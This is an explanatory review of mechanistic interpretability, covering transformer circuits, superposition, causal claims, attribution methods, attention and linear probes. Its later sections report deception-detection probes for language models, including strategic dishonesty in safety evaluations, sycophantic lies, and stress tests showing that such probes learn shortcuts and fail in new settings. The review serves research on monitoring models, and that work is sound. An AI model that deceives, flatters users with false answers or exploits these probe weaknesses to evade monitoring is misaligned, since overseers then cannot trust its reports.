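# Mechanistic interpretability of language models: probes, steering, sparse autoencoders and the question of causal understanding

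## What is inside a language model, and what counts as a causal claim about it?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Much of the work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Training adjusts the billions of numbers in such a model until it predicts text well, but no one writes down what any given number is for. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares understanding such a model to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

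Researchers disagree about what the word "mechanistic" implies. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, apply it to any work that describes the inside of a model. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set a stricter standard. They argue that saying a component computes something, or controls a behaviour, is a causal claim and needs causal evidence.

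The field's most used tools are linear probes, activation steering and sparse autoencoders. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of a text from the model's internal numbers. Activation steering changes those numbers while the model runs. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that breaks the numbers into parts that people may be able to name. To judge what these tools can show, we first need to know what the numbers are.

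### One prompt, from tokens to scores

Rai and colleagues use the prompt "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D". The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens in this prompt are "Mr", "D", "urs", "ley", "was", "thin", "and", "bold", the full stop, "Mr" and "D". The model has to predict the next token, and the sensible continuation is "urs".

Language models of this kind are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017. The model looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a table with one row for every entry in its vocabulary. Each row is a list of numbers, a few hundred in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The token's row becomes the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at that token's position that every later layer reads from and adds to. At this stage the vector holds little more than the token's identity, so the two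 D's start with the same values, apart from any information the model adds about their position in the text.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 of them in GPT-3). Each layer computes two updates and adds them to what is already there:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at the current position by a learned matrix to get a query. It multiplies the vectors at this and all earlier positions by two other matrices to get a key and a value for each position. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score for that position, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The head averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by one more matrix, and adds the result to the residual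 stream.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, typically four times as long, applies a non-linear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the MLP's neurons.

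In the Dursley prompt, two attention heads in different layers can largely produce the prediction. The earlier one, a previous-token head, writes into the residual stream at "urs" that the token before it was D. At the final D, the query of the later one, an induction head, matches positions that follow an earlier D. The head therefore attends to "urs" and copies that token forward as a prediction. The pair forms a circuit, a set of components and connections that carry out a computation. It needs two layers because the later head depends on what the earlier one has written. Elhage and colleagues found such heads in toy models that had attention layers but no MLPs, and they reported much less success with MLPs.

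After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix. This gives a score, called a logit, for each entry in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the circuit has worked, "urs" gets one of the highest probabilities.

### From numbers to features

A researcher with access to a language model can record every number in its computation and change any of them mid-run. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Mounk in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that a neuroscientist may need five years to study a handful of neurons in a mouse, while a computer scientist can look at billions of neural signals within minutes. He said it is still an open question what information the signals hold and which of it the network uses.

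An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer and one token position. The architecture gives no reason to expect any single number in the residual stream, such as the 417th, to stand for something. Rotating the whole space, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, would change the numbers inside the model but leave its outputs exactly the same. In practice some coordinates do stand out, which Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* provisionally attributes to the Adam optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters in training. The architecture does single out individual MLP neurons, because the non-linear function acts on each of them separately.

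Researchers therefore look for directions, which are vectors in the space of activations. The projection of an activation onto a direction measures how far the activation points that way. It is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the activation and the direction, after the direction has been scaled to length one. In two dimensions, for example, the activation (2, 1) has a projection of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 onto the direction (0.6, 0.8). A feature is a property of the text or the task that the model is thought to represent, such as that the text is in French or that the request is harmful. Researchers can measure a projection correctly and still be wrong that it corresponds to a feature.

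The linear representation hypothesis holds that many features correspond to directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write it as a sum. If features 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths x₁, x₂, …, and each has its own direction W₁, W₂, …, then the activation is

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

The features may be complicated functions of the input; only the step from features to activation has to be linear. The hypothesis matters because linear probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders all work with directions.

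The oldest support for the linear representation hypothesis comes from word embeddings, where the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman". Such findings can be fragile. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known set of embeddings solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one. Results also depend on which feature researchers look for. Probes on a model trained on records of the board game Othello could tell black stones from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, which looked like evidence against the hypothesis. When researchers probed for "my" stones and "your" stones instead, accuracy reached 99%.

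Lee and colleagues also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version looks doubtful. Language models appear, for example, to arrange the days of the week in a circle, which a single direction cannot represent. Many cases support the weak version, but it is hard to see what could refute it, and a success with one feature in one model does not show that the next feature or model will work the same way. A third version holds that one can measure a concept with a linear probe and change it by adding a vector. The best-known proofs linking measuring and changing a concept cover only the last layer, just before the unembedding, whereas much of the work with probes and steering targets the middle of the network.

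According to the superposition hypothesis, a model also stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning each was usually absent, it stored more than two, with some interference between them.

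Five features whose directions are spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle show how this can work and when it fails. When one feature is active at strength 1, its two neighbours have a reading of 0.31 and the other two have −0.81. If the network subtracts 0.31 from every reading and sets negative results to zero, only the active feature's reading remains, reduced to 0.69. When two features that are not neighbours are active, each lowers the other's reading to 0.19, which the subtraction removes. The inactive feature between them has a reading of 0.62, which is still positive after the subtraction, so the network recovers only that feature and misses the two active ones. Such errors do little harm as long as features rarely occur together, which is why sparsity matters to the argument.

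If features outnumber neurons in this way, unrelated features have to share neurons, and a single neuron will look polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in an image model that fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is one explanation of it. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists others, including features that are at right angles to one another but do not line up with the neurons.

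Both ideas are still hypotheses. Elhage and colleagues themselves called it "very unclear" what to generalize from their toy models to real networks. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) add in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that most studies of superposition have made the idealized assumption that features are sparse and uncorrelated. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes that superposition caused the classic cases of polysemanticity.

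### Three questions about a refusal

Suppose a researcher suspects that a certain activation in a middle layer of a chatbot's model is related to its refusal of some requests, such as one for instructions to build a weapon. Joshi and colleagues use this example to sort the claims one might make into the three levels of computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy: association, intervention and counterfactuals.

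A question about association asks whether the state predicts refusal. The researcher collects prompts, notes which ones the model refuses, records the activation h on each, and checks whether knowing h improves the guess:

p(refusal | h) ≠ p(refusal)

If the activation predicts refusal, then refusal is decodable from this layer. This doesn't yet show that the layer computes refusal, or even that the model represents refusal there. Something earlier in the network could affect both the activation and the refusal. If the refused prompts mention explosives more often than the others do, an activation that only tracks talk of explosives can predict refusal well, even if it plays no part in causing it.

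To intervene, the researcher replaces h with another value h′, leaves the rest of the computation intact, and compares the refusal rate with the rate in untouched runs. In Pearl's notation, this compares p(refusal | do(h := h′)) with p(refusal), where "do" marks a value that someone has set rather than observed. A clear difference rules out the possibility that the activation is a by-product with no effect on refusal, and it supports the claim that a change at this point changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that this is the only refusal mechanism, since edits elsewhere may also change refusal, or that the effect will hold against a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round the model's refusals.

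Joshi and colleagues point to cases in which a probe predicts a property from the activations with high accuracy, but steering along the same direction does not reliably change the behaviour.

A counterfactual question concerns a single case. For example, if a model answered a particular jailbreak prompt with harmful instructions, what change to its activations would have made it refuse? A researcher can test a proposed change by rerunning the same prompt with the same random choices and that change in place. A clinical trial cannot do the equivalent, because a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. If the model now refuses, the claim holds for that change and that run. Extending it to other prompts requires an account of how the internal variables depend on one another. Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims about unobserved interventions as largely unverifiable without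 controlled supervision. This is a problem because the explanations people most want are often claims of this sort. "It refused because it recognised the request as harmful" implies that the model would have answered differently without that recognition.

Evidence at one level of the hierarchy does not support a claim at the next. Even evidence of the right kind can fit several explanations, a problem called identifiability. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

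### What can change a behaviour and what ordinarily produces it

A researcher can raise a model's refusal rate by editing an activation without showing that the model ordinarily relies on that same state to refuse. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) centres on this difference. It distinguishes control, where editing a feature changes a behaviour, from use, where the model's own computation depends on the feature.

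An edit's effect may not show how a model normally works, because edits are often large. Every internal quantity has a natural range, the values it takes on ordinary inputs without intervention. Suppose the projection onto a proposed refusal direction lies between 0 and 8 on ordinary prompts, including harmful ones, and the model begins to refuse harmless requests only when someone raises it to 40. The edit does cause those refusals, but the projection never reaches 40 in normal operation, and such a large change may activate later parts of the network that play no role in ordinary refusals.

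A researcher can also wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use a component. If several components carry the same information, removing one may not change the model's output, because the others compensate.

Che and Li address this problem by using only values that ordinary inputs produce. To test a refusal direction, a researcher would take the projection onto it from a prompt that the model refuses, write that value into a closely matched prompt that the model answers, and measure how far the behaviour moves towards refusal, then repeat the test in reverse. If large pushes along the direction work but these exchanges have little effect, the direction may still be useful for steering, but there is little reason to think that the model's ordinary refusals depend on it.

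## How do these methods differ from earlier explanations of a model's output?

A researcher has to change something inside the model to test a refusal direction. The best-known explanation methods of the 2010s instead score each part of the input for its contribution to the output. The user sees these scores as a heatmap over an image (a saliency map) or a ranking of the words in a text. Researchers call these methods post-hoc because they apply them to a model that is already trained. Papers about them usually use "features" to mean the parts of the input, rather than the properties that a model represents internally.

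### Scoring the words of a sentence

Suppose a classifier reads the review "The film was not bad" and gives it a 0.70 probability of being positive. Removing "bad" lowers the probability to 0.40, removing "not" lowers it to 0.10, and removing both lowers it to 0.50. These numbers are invented, and the other three words don't affect the probability.

The simplest way to score a word is to delete it and measure how much the output falls. This gives +0.60 for "not" and +0.30 for "bad".

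SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It adds the words back one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages over every possible order. If "not" comes first, the probability goes from 0.50 to 0.40, a change of −0.10. If "not" comes after "bad", the probability goes from 0.10 to 0.70, a change of +0.60. The average is +0.25. For "bad" the two changes are −0.40 and +0.30, which average −0.05. The scores add up to 0.20, the difference between the full sentence and the sentence with neither word. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that always add up to this difference, assign zero to absent inputs, and never fall when a model changes so that an input contributes more. Most models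 cannot process an input with missing parts, so in practice SHAP averages over values those parts might have taken.

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), deletes random sets of words, runs the model on each shortened text, and fits a linear model to the results. If f is the original model, g the linear one and π(z) a weight that is larger for texts z closer to the original, LIME minimises

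Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

while limiting how many words g may use. The coefficients of g are the scores. Suppose LIME uses all four versions of the review, with a weight of 1 for the full sentence, ½ for each version with one word missing and ¼ for the version with both missing. The best fit then gives +0.37 for "not" and +0.07 for "bad".

| Method | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one word | +0.60 | +0.30 |
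| SHAP | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| LIME | +0.37 | +0.07 |

The methods give "bad" different signs, even though they are applied to the same model and their arithmetic is correct. SHAP gives it a slightly negative score because it also counts the case in which "bad" appears without "not". Deleting "bad" from this review would lower the probability that it is positive from 0.70 to 0.40, so a user who took the negative score to mean that the deletion would raise it would be wrong. A single score per word also cannot show that "not" reverses the effect of "bad", which is probably what the user wanted to know.

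Such scores can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. They found that words such as "Posting" and "Host" drove one of its predictions. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. They could tell that the classifier had picked up an accident of the dataset without looking inside it.

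### Gradients and attention

Gradient methods measure the effect of a tiny change to an input. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used the gradient of a class score to make saliency maps for images. For text, a researcher can take the gradient with respect to each word's embedding and combine its entries into one score for that word.

A gradient can be zero even when the input matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 if x were 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, takes a baseline such as a black image and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

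score of input i = (xᵢ − baselineᵢ) × average gradient for input i along the line

In the example, the average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so x gets a score of 1. Integrated gradients, like SHAP, always produces scores that add up to the difference between the output and its baseline value, but the two methods can divide that difference differently. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, one rising from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley rule splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".

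Attention weights seemed to explain a model's output without any extra calculation, because the model already produces a weight for each word. Many papers displayed these weights as a heatmap of the words responsible for the output.

### Testing the scores

A saliency map that reflects what a model has learned should change when the model loses that learning. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, barely changed even when every weight was random. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had become random, but the correlation between the original and new scores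 fell to about zero almost immediately when the comparison kept their signs.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the labels. Integrated gradients still produced saliency maps in which a handwritten digit was easy to see, though many of the attributions had changed sign. An edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all, produced pictures much like some of the saliency maps. A saliency map can therefore look sensible because the object has clear edges.

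*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the result of the weight test depends on the data. Guided Backpropagation passed on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. This weakens the case against that method, but it doesn't justify judging a map by its looks.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked what a user can infer from a correct attribution score. Suppose a model has one input, x, with a baseline of 0 and a current value of 1. In model A, the output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1.2 at x = 0.8, then falls, passing through 1 at x = 1. In model B, the output rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at x = 1 and keeps rising. With this baseline, SHAP and integrated gradients give x a score of 1 in both models, because the output is 1 higher at x = 1 than at the baseline. Yet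 a small increase in x from its current value lowers the output of A and raises the output of B.

The theorem generalises this example to every method that is complete (the scores add up to the difference from the baseline) and linear (if the model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function). SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that some of the baseline lies away from the input in question and that the class of models is rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks are. Under these conditions, if a user tries to distinguish two kinds of local behaviour from the scores alone, the chance of recognising the first kind plus the chance of recognising the second, each taken over the worst model of that kind, cannot exceed 1, the total achieved by tossing a coin.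 The proof keeps the model fixed near the input and changes it elsewhere to give the score any chosen value.

Explanations of trained networks might be more reliable than this worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether SHAP and integrated gradients could show whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. Both methods were close to random guessing. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. The theorem has exceptions, such as linear models, and it doesn't directly cover the choice between keeping and deleting a word, which has only two values. But a reader could draw the same false inference from the SHAP score of "bad" in the film review. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know,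 then changing the input and rerunning the model. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups of inputs together.

Another dispute was over whether attention weights explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied classifiers and question-answering models built on LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. They first compared how attention and gradients ranked the words, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The averages ran from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. The researchers then changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. In one negative film review, the largest weight was on "waste". A different set of weights emphasised "was" but left the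 output at 0.01, and randomly shuffling the weights typically changed it by only 0.006. Shuffling did change some predictions substantially, for instance when a model detected diabetes in a hospital record.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with gradients but objected to the swapped weights. The network had learned to compute its attention weights together with everything else, whereas Jain and Wallace replaced them after training, separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could be one explanation among several.

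Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the models needed attention at all. On one set of news articles, a network with equal weights on every word scored 0.960 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, against 0.964 with learned attention. Shuffling the weights reveals little on a task like this, where they hardly matter. In a further test, they gave attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately from its neighbours. On the diabetes task, this network had an F1 of 0.753 with the original weights, 0.404 with equal weights and 0.503 with weights from a network they had trained to attend differently. The learned weights evidently carry information about which words matter, but this test doesn't show whether the original model made its prediction because of them.

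Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, found that attention is a noisy predictor of the importance of inputs. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined language models told not to use a certain word. The average attention on the words "Do not" was 0.006 both when the model obeyed and when it failed, so this average could not explain the difference.

Jain and Wallace suspected that attention weights explain a model's output poorly because the vector at each word may already hold information from the whole text when an LSTM assigns the weights. Transformers have the same problem. In the Dursley prompt, a heatmap of the induction head's attention would show that the head attends to "urs", but not what the previous-token head had written there.

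### From a ranking to a mechanism

Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, require an attribution method to give two networks the same scores if they produce the same output for every input, whatever happens inside them. This makes sense for someone who only wants to divide credit among the inputs, but a mechanistic explanation has to distinguish networks that compute the same outputs in different ways. For example, one film-review classifier might have memorised "not bad" as a phrase, while another computes the sentiment of "bad" and then reverses it. If their outputs always agree, integrated gradients gives both classifiers the same scores.

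*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines such an explanation as a description of internal variables and causal pathways that makes predictions about new examples and that researchers can test by intervening. For the second classifier, a researcher might propose that an attention head carries information about the preceding "not" to the position of "bad", where an MLP reverses the sentiment. To test this, the researcher could run the model on "not bad", replace the head's output with its output on "very bad", and see whether the prediction turns negative. The proposal also implies that the same head should matter in "not dull", whereas a ranking of the words in one sentence implies nothing about other sentences.

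LIME and SHAP, like many mechanistic methods, intervene on a model. They change the input and rerun the model thousands of times, which tests the input's causal effect on the output. Mechanistic interventions instead change something inside the model, such as an attention head. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) comes close to treating intervention as unique to mechanistic research when it contrasts causal manipulation of heads with methods that observe correlations. Both kinds of experiment can also push a model outside its ordinary conditions. Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that a score may drop after someone alters pixels merely because the network has never seen such an image.

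The term "post-hoc" doesn't separate these methods from earlier explanations either, because researchers also fit probes and sparse autoencoders to a finished model. A good fit may not reveal what the model has learned. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, recall that many early probing methods, without proper controls, seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. Experiments on networks with random weights raise a similar objection to sparse autoencoders. *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly groups linear probes with saliency maps and attention heatmaps, as clues that don't establish a mechanism by themselves.

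Mechanistic explanations are narrow in scope. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, and that a circuit may be only one of several mechanisms behind a behaviour. Mechanistic methods also require access to the model's internals. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) used a method based on SHAP because it studied how adjectives in a prompt affect models available only through a company's interface.

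### The revival, and the argument over a word

The term "mechanistic interpretability" was originally meant to distance the research from saliency maps. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah coined it, and it first appeared in public in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that he and other OpenAI researchers began publishing in March 2020. In these articles, they tried to explain image models through their neurons and the weights that connect them. Several of the researchers then moved to Anthropic, where they studied transformer circuits and induction heads in language models in 2021 and 2022.

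This approach was new in computer vision but much less so in language research, where, since about 2016, academics had been probing recurrent networks for grammar, studying attention and looking for neurons that tracked sentiment. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how the newcomers, many of whom came to the subject through worries about existential risk from AI, shared their results on forums and at invitation-only workshops. Many established researchers did not know about this growing community. When its papers began to appear at academic conferences, some of them complained that the newcomers were rediscovering old methods.

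In 2023 two groups reported that sparse autoencoders could break activations into parts that people found easier to interpret than neurons. Many follow-up papers appeared in 2024, some on much larger models. Enthusiasm faded in 2025, after benchmarks in which simpler methods often did as well or better. Interest revived in 2026, and some of the new work, including the papers by Joshi and colleagues and by Che and Li, is about what evidence a causal claim needs.

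Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic" interpretability. In the strict technical sense, it covers only research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model. In a looser technical sense, it covers any study of a model's internals. The term can also refer to work by the community that grew out of the Circuits research, or to interpretability research as a whole. They attribute the spread of this broadest meaning partly to the advisors, grants and free food that the field offered.

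Some researchers want a narrower meaning than any of these, in which an explanation must trace the complete causal path from input to output. Identifying induction heads would not be enough, because one would also have to explain how the model recognises the repetition and turns the copied information into a prediction. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also requires a step-by-step causal account that refers to real entities within the model and that experiments could prove wrong.

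In practice, whether a method is called mechanistic often depends on who uses it. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that a popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the field, counted activation patching as mechanistic but did not count the paper it credited with the technique. The term was coined to exclude gradient-based attribution, but the field has since adopted that method as one of its tools. Probing is older than the label, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that researchers now often classify it as mechanistic.

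## What does a linear probe show?

Researchers usually answer questions about association, such as whether an activation predicts refusal, by training a linear probe. They have trained probes for parts of speech, the truth of a statement, deception, and whether a model treats its prompt as a test.

### Building a probe

The researcher collects texts that have the property and texts that lack it, runs the model on each, and records the activation h at a chosen layer and token, often the last one. The language model stays fixed, and only the probe learns. Logistic regression gives each coordinate of h a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

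p = σ(w · h + c), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training chooses the weights w and the constant c to minimise

− Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for texts with the property and 0 for the others. This loss is largest when the probe is confident and wrong.

A simpler method subtracts one class average from the other:

d = mean of h with the property − mean of h without it

A new activation's score is its projection onto d, and the researcher picks a threshold. Both methods produce a direction, but w and d can differ. Logistic regression can use a coordinate whose average is the same in both classes if it helps separate them when combined with other coordinates.

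The researcher then tests the probe on new texts. A common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random text with the property scores higher than a random text without it. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank texts the wrong way round. New texts from the same dataset share its incidental patterns, which the probe may have learned instead of the property, so texts from other settings are a harder test.

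One widely copied method comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) used it with 306 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair contain the same true fact, but one comes after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and the other after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. Because the facts are identical, the probe cannot tell the examples apart by the wording of the fact. On a new response, the probe scores every token and the researcher averages the scores.

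### A perfect probe on the wrong coordinate

In a toy model, the activation has two coordinates, a and b, and the output is 3a. Half of the activations in the training data are (1, 1), with a positive label, and half are (−1, −1), with a negative label, so b always equals a. A probe with weights (0, 1) reads only b and gets every example right. Changing the activation (1, 1) to (1, −1) flips the probe's answer, but the output stays at 3. If (1, 1) is changed to (−1, 1) instead, the output becomes −3 and the probe's answer stays the same.

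More data of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) give identical scores on every example. The difference of means is (2, 2), which gives both coordinates equal weight. Adding that vector to an activation changes the output, but only through a, so a direction that works for steering can still include a component that does not affect the output.

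### What the probe learns by itself

A probe can also do well by memorising. Activations usually retain the identity of the current word, so a powerful probe could learn that "dog" is a noun and "the" a determiner even if the model represented nothing about grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of this goes on. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew a random tag from the 45 that the real part-of-speech task uses. The word keeps that tag wherever it appears, so a probe can learn the tags only by memorising them. They then defined

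selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the first layer of ELMo, a language model built on LSTMs, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0. An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The MLP's extra capacity added 0.1 points on the real task and allowed much more memorisation. Cutting it to ten hidden units raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

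Layers can also rank differently on selectivity than on accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may arise because probes can identify words more easily from it.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that a probe's success at predicting random tags need not come entirely from the probe. If the activation identifies the word, it also contains the information the control task needs. The paper's own prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags and so looked unselective, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite.

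Control tasks work best when they target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. The control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. The probe on b in the two-coordinate model could also pass a test like this, because b does hold the information.

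### Deception probes in new settings

Examples in which a and b differ would reveal the probe that relies on b, and researchers have looked for similar cases to test deception probes. The honest and dishonest examples in each pair differ only in the instruction, so a probe might learn to recognise deception or something else that goes with the instruction.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes, three of them from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, on models playing characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 answers from three models. Each question had a true answer from the ordinary assistant and a false one from the character. At first, the true answers followed the ordinary prompt and the false ones followed a character prompt, so a probe could separate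 them by detecting the prompt alone. The researchers then placed both answers after the character prompt.

In another test, the correct answer broke an instruction. The prompt might ask for 7 + 6 in square brackets, with "(13)" as the correct reply and "[11]" as the wrong one. These are the AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training data of the probe | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Correct answer breaks instruction |
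|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| Simple facts, plus questions whose prompt demands a wrong answer (von Klinski) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The low scores in the last column suggest that many probes had learned something closer to "follows instructions" than to "true". Every earlier probe fell below chance on this test except the yes-or-no probe, which had ranked answers the wrong way round in the first test. The new probe's perfect score is unsurprising, since von Klinski and colleagues designed its training data to remove this shortcut. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence. But on Gemma 4 31B, an earlier probe did almost perfectly on all three of their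 tests for known shortcuts and still scored 0.171 when the answers shared a character prompt. There are probably other shortcuts nobody has identified.

The results also depend on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count any answer that contradicts what the ordinary assistant would say. A probe that tracks the beliefs of the character the model is playing fails by this standard, although someone playing a part is not obviously lying.

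A model can have a shared truth direction even when a probe fails to transfer. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe for one kind usually worked on the others, but it scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model drops its own answer to agree with the user, and on cases where the user expects false statements. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them. It needed examples of each, so its success is little evidence that it would detect a kind of lie missing from the training data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), which tested probes on ten deception datasets, argues for probes aimed at particular kinds of deception.

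### Removing what the probe reads

A researcher can test whether the model relies on decodable information by removing it and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) train a linear probe and remove the directions it uses from the activations. They then train a new probe on what is left and repeat until no probe beats always guessing the most common label by more than one percentage point. The model then runs its remaining layers on the altered activations.

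They tried this on the last layer of BERT, a language model that predicts a word from the words on both sides of it. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
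| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT's predictions seem to depend on part of speech, because removing that information did far more damage than random removal. The start of a phrase was easy to decode, but removing that information did no harm. The collapse for grammatical dependencies is harder to interpret, because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations at random was nearly as destructive. Across the six properties Elazar and colleagues studied, probe accuracy did not predict how much damage removal would do.

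Even the result for phrases applies only to one layer and one kind of input. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word BERT had to predict, as in its training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5. Both drops were slightly larger than those from random removal. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

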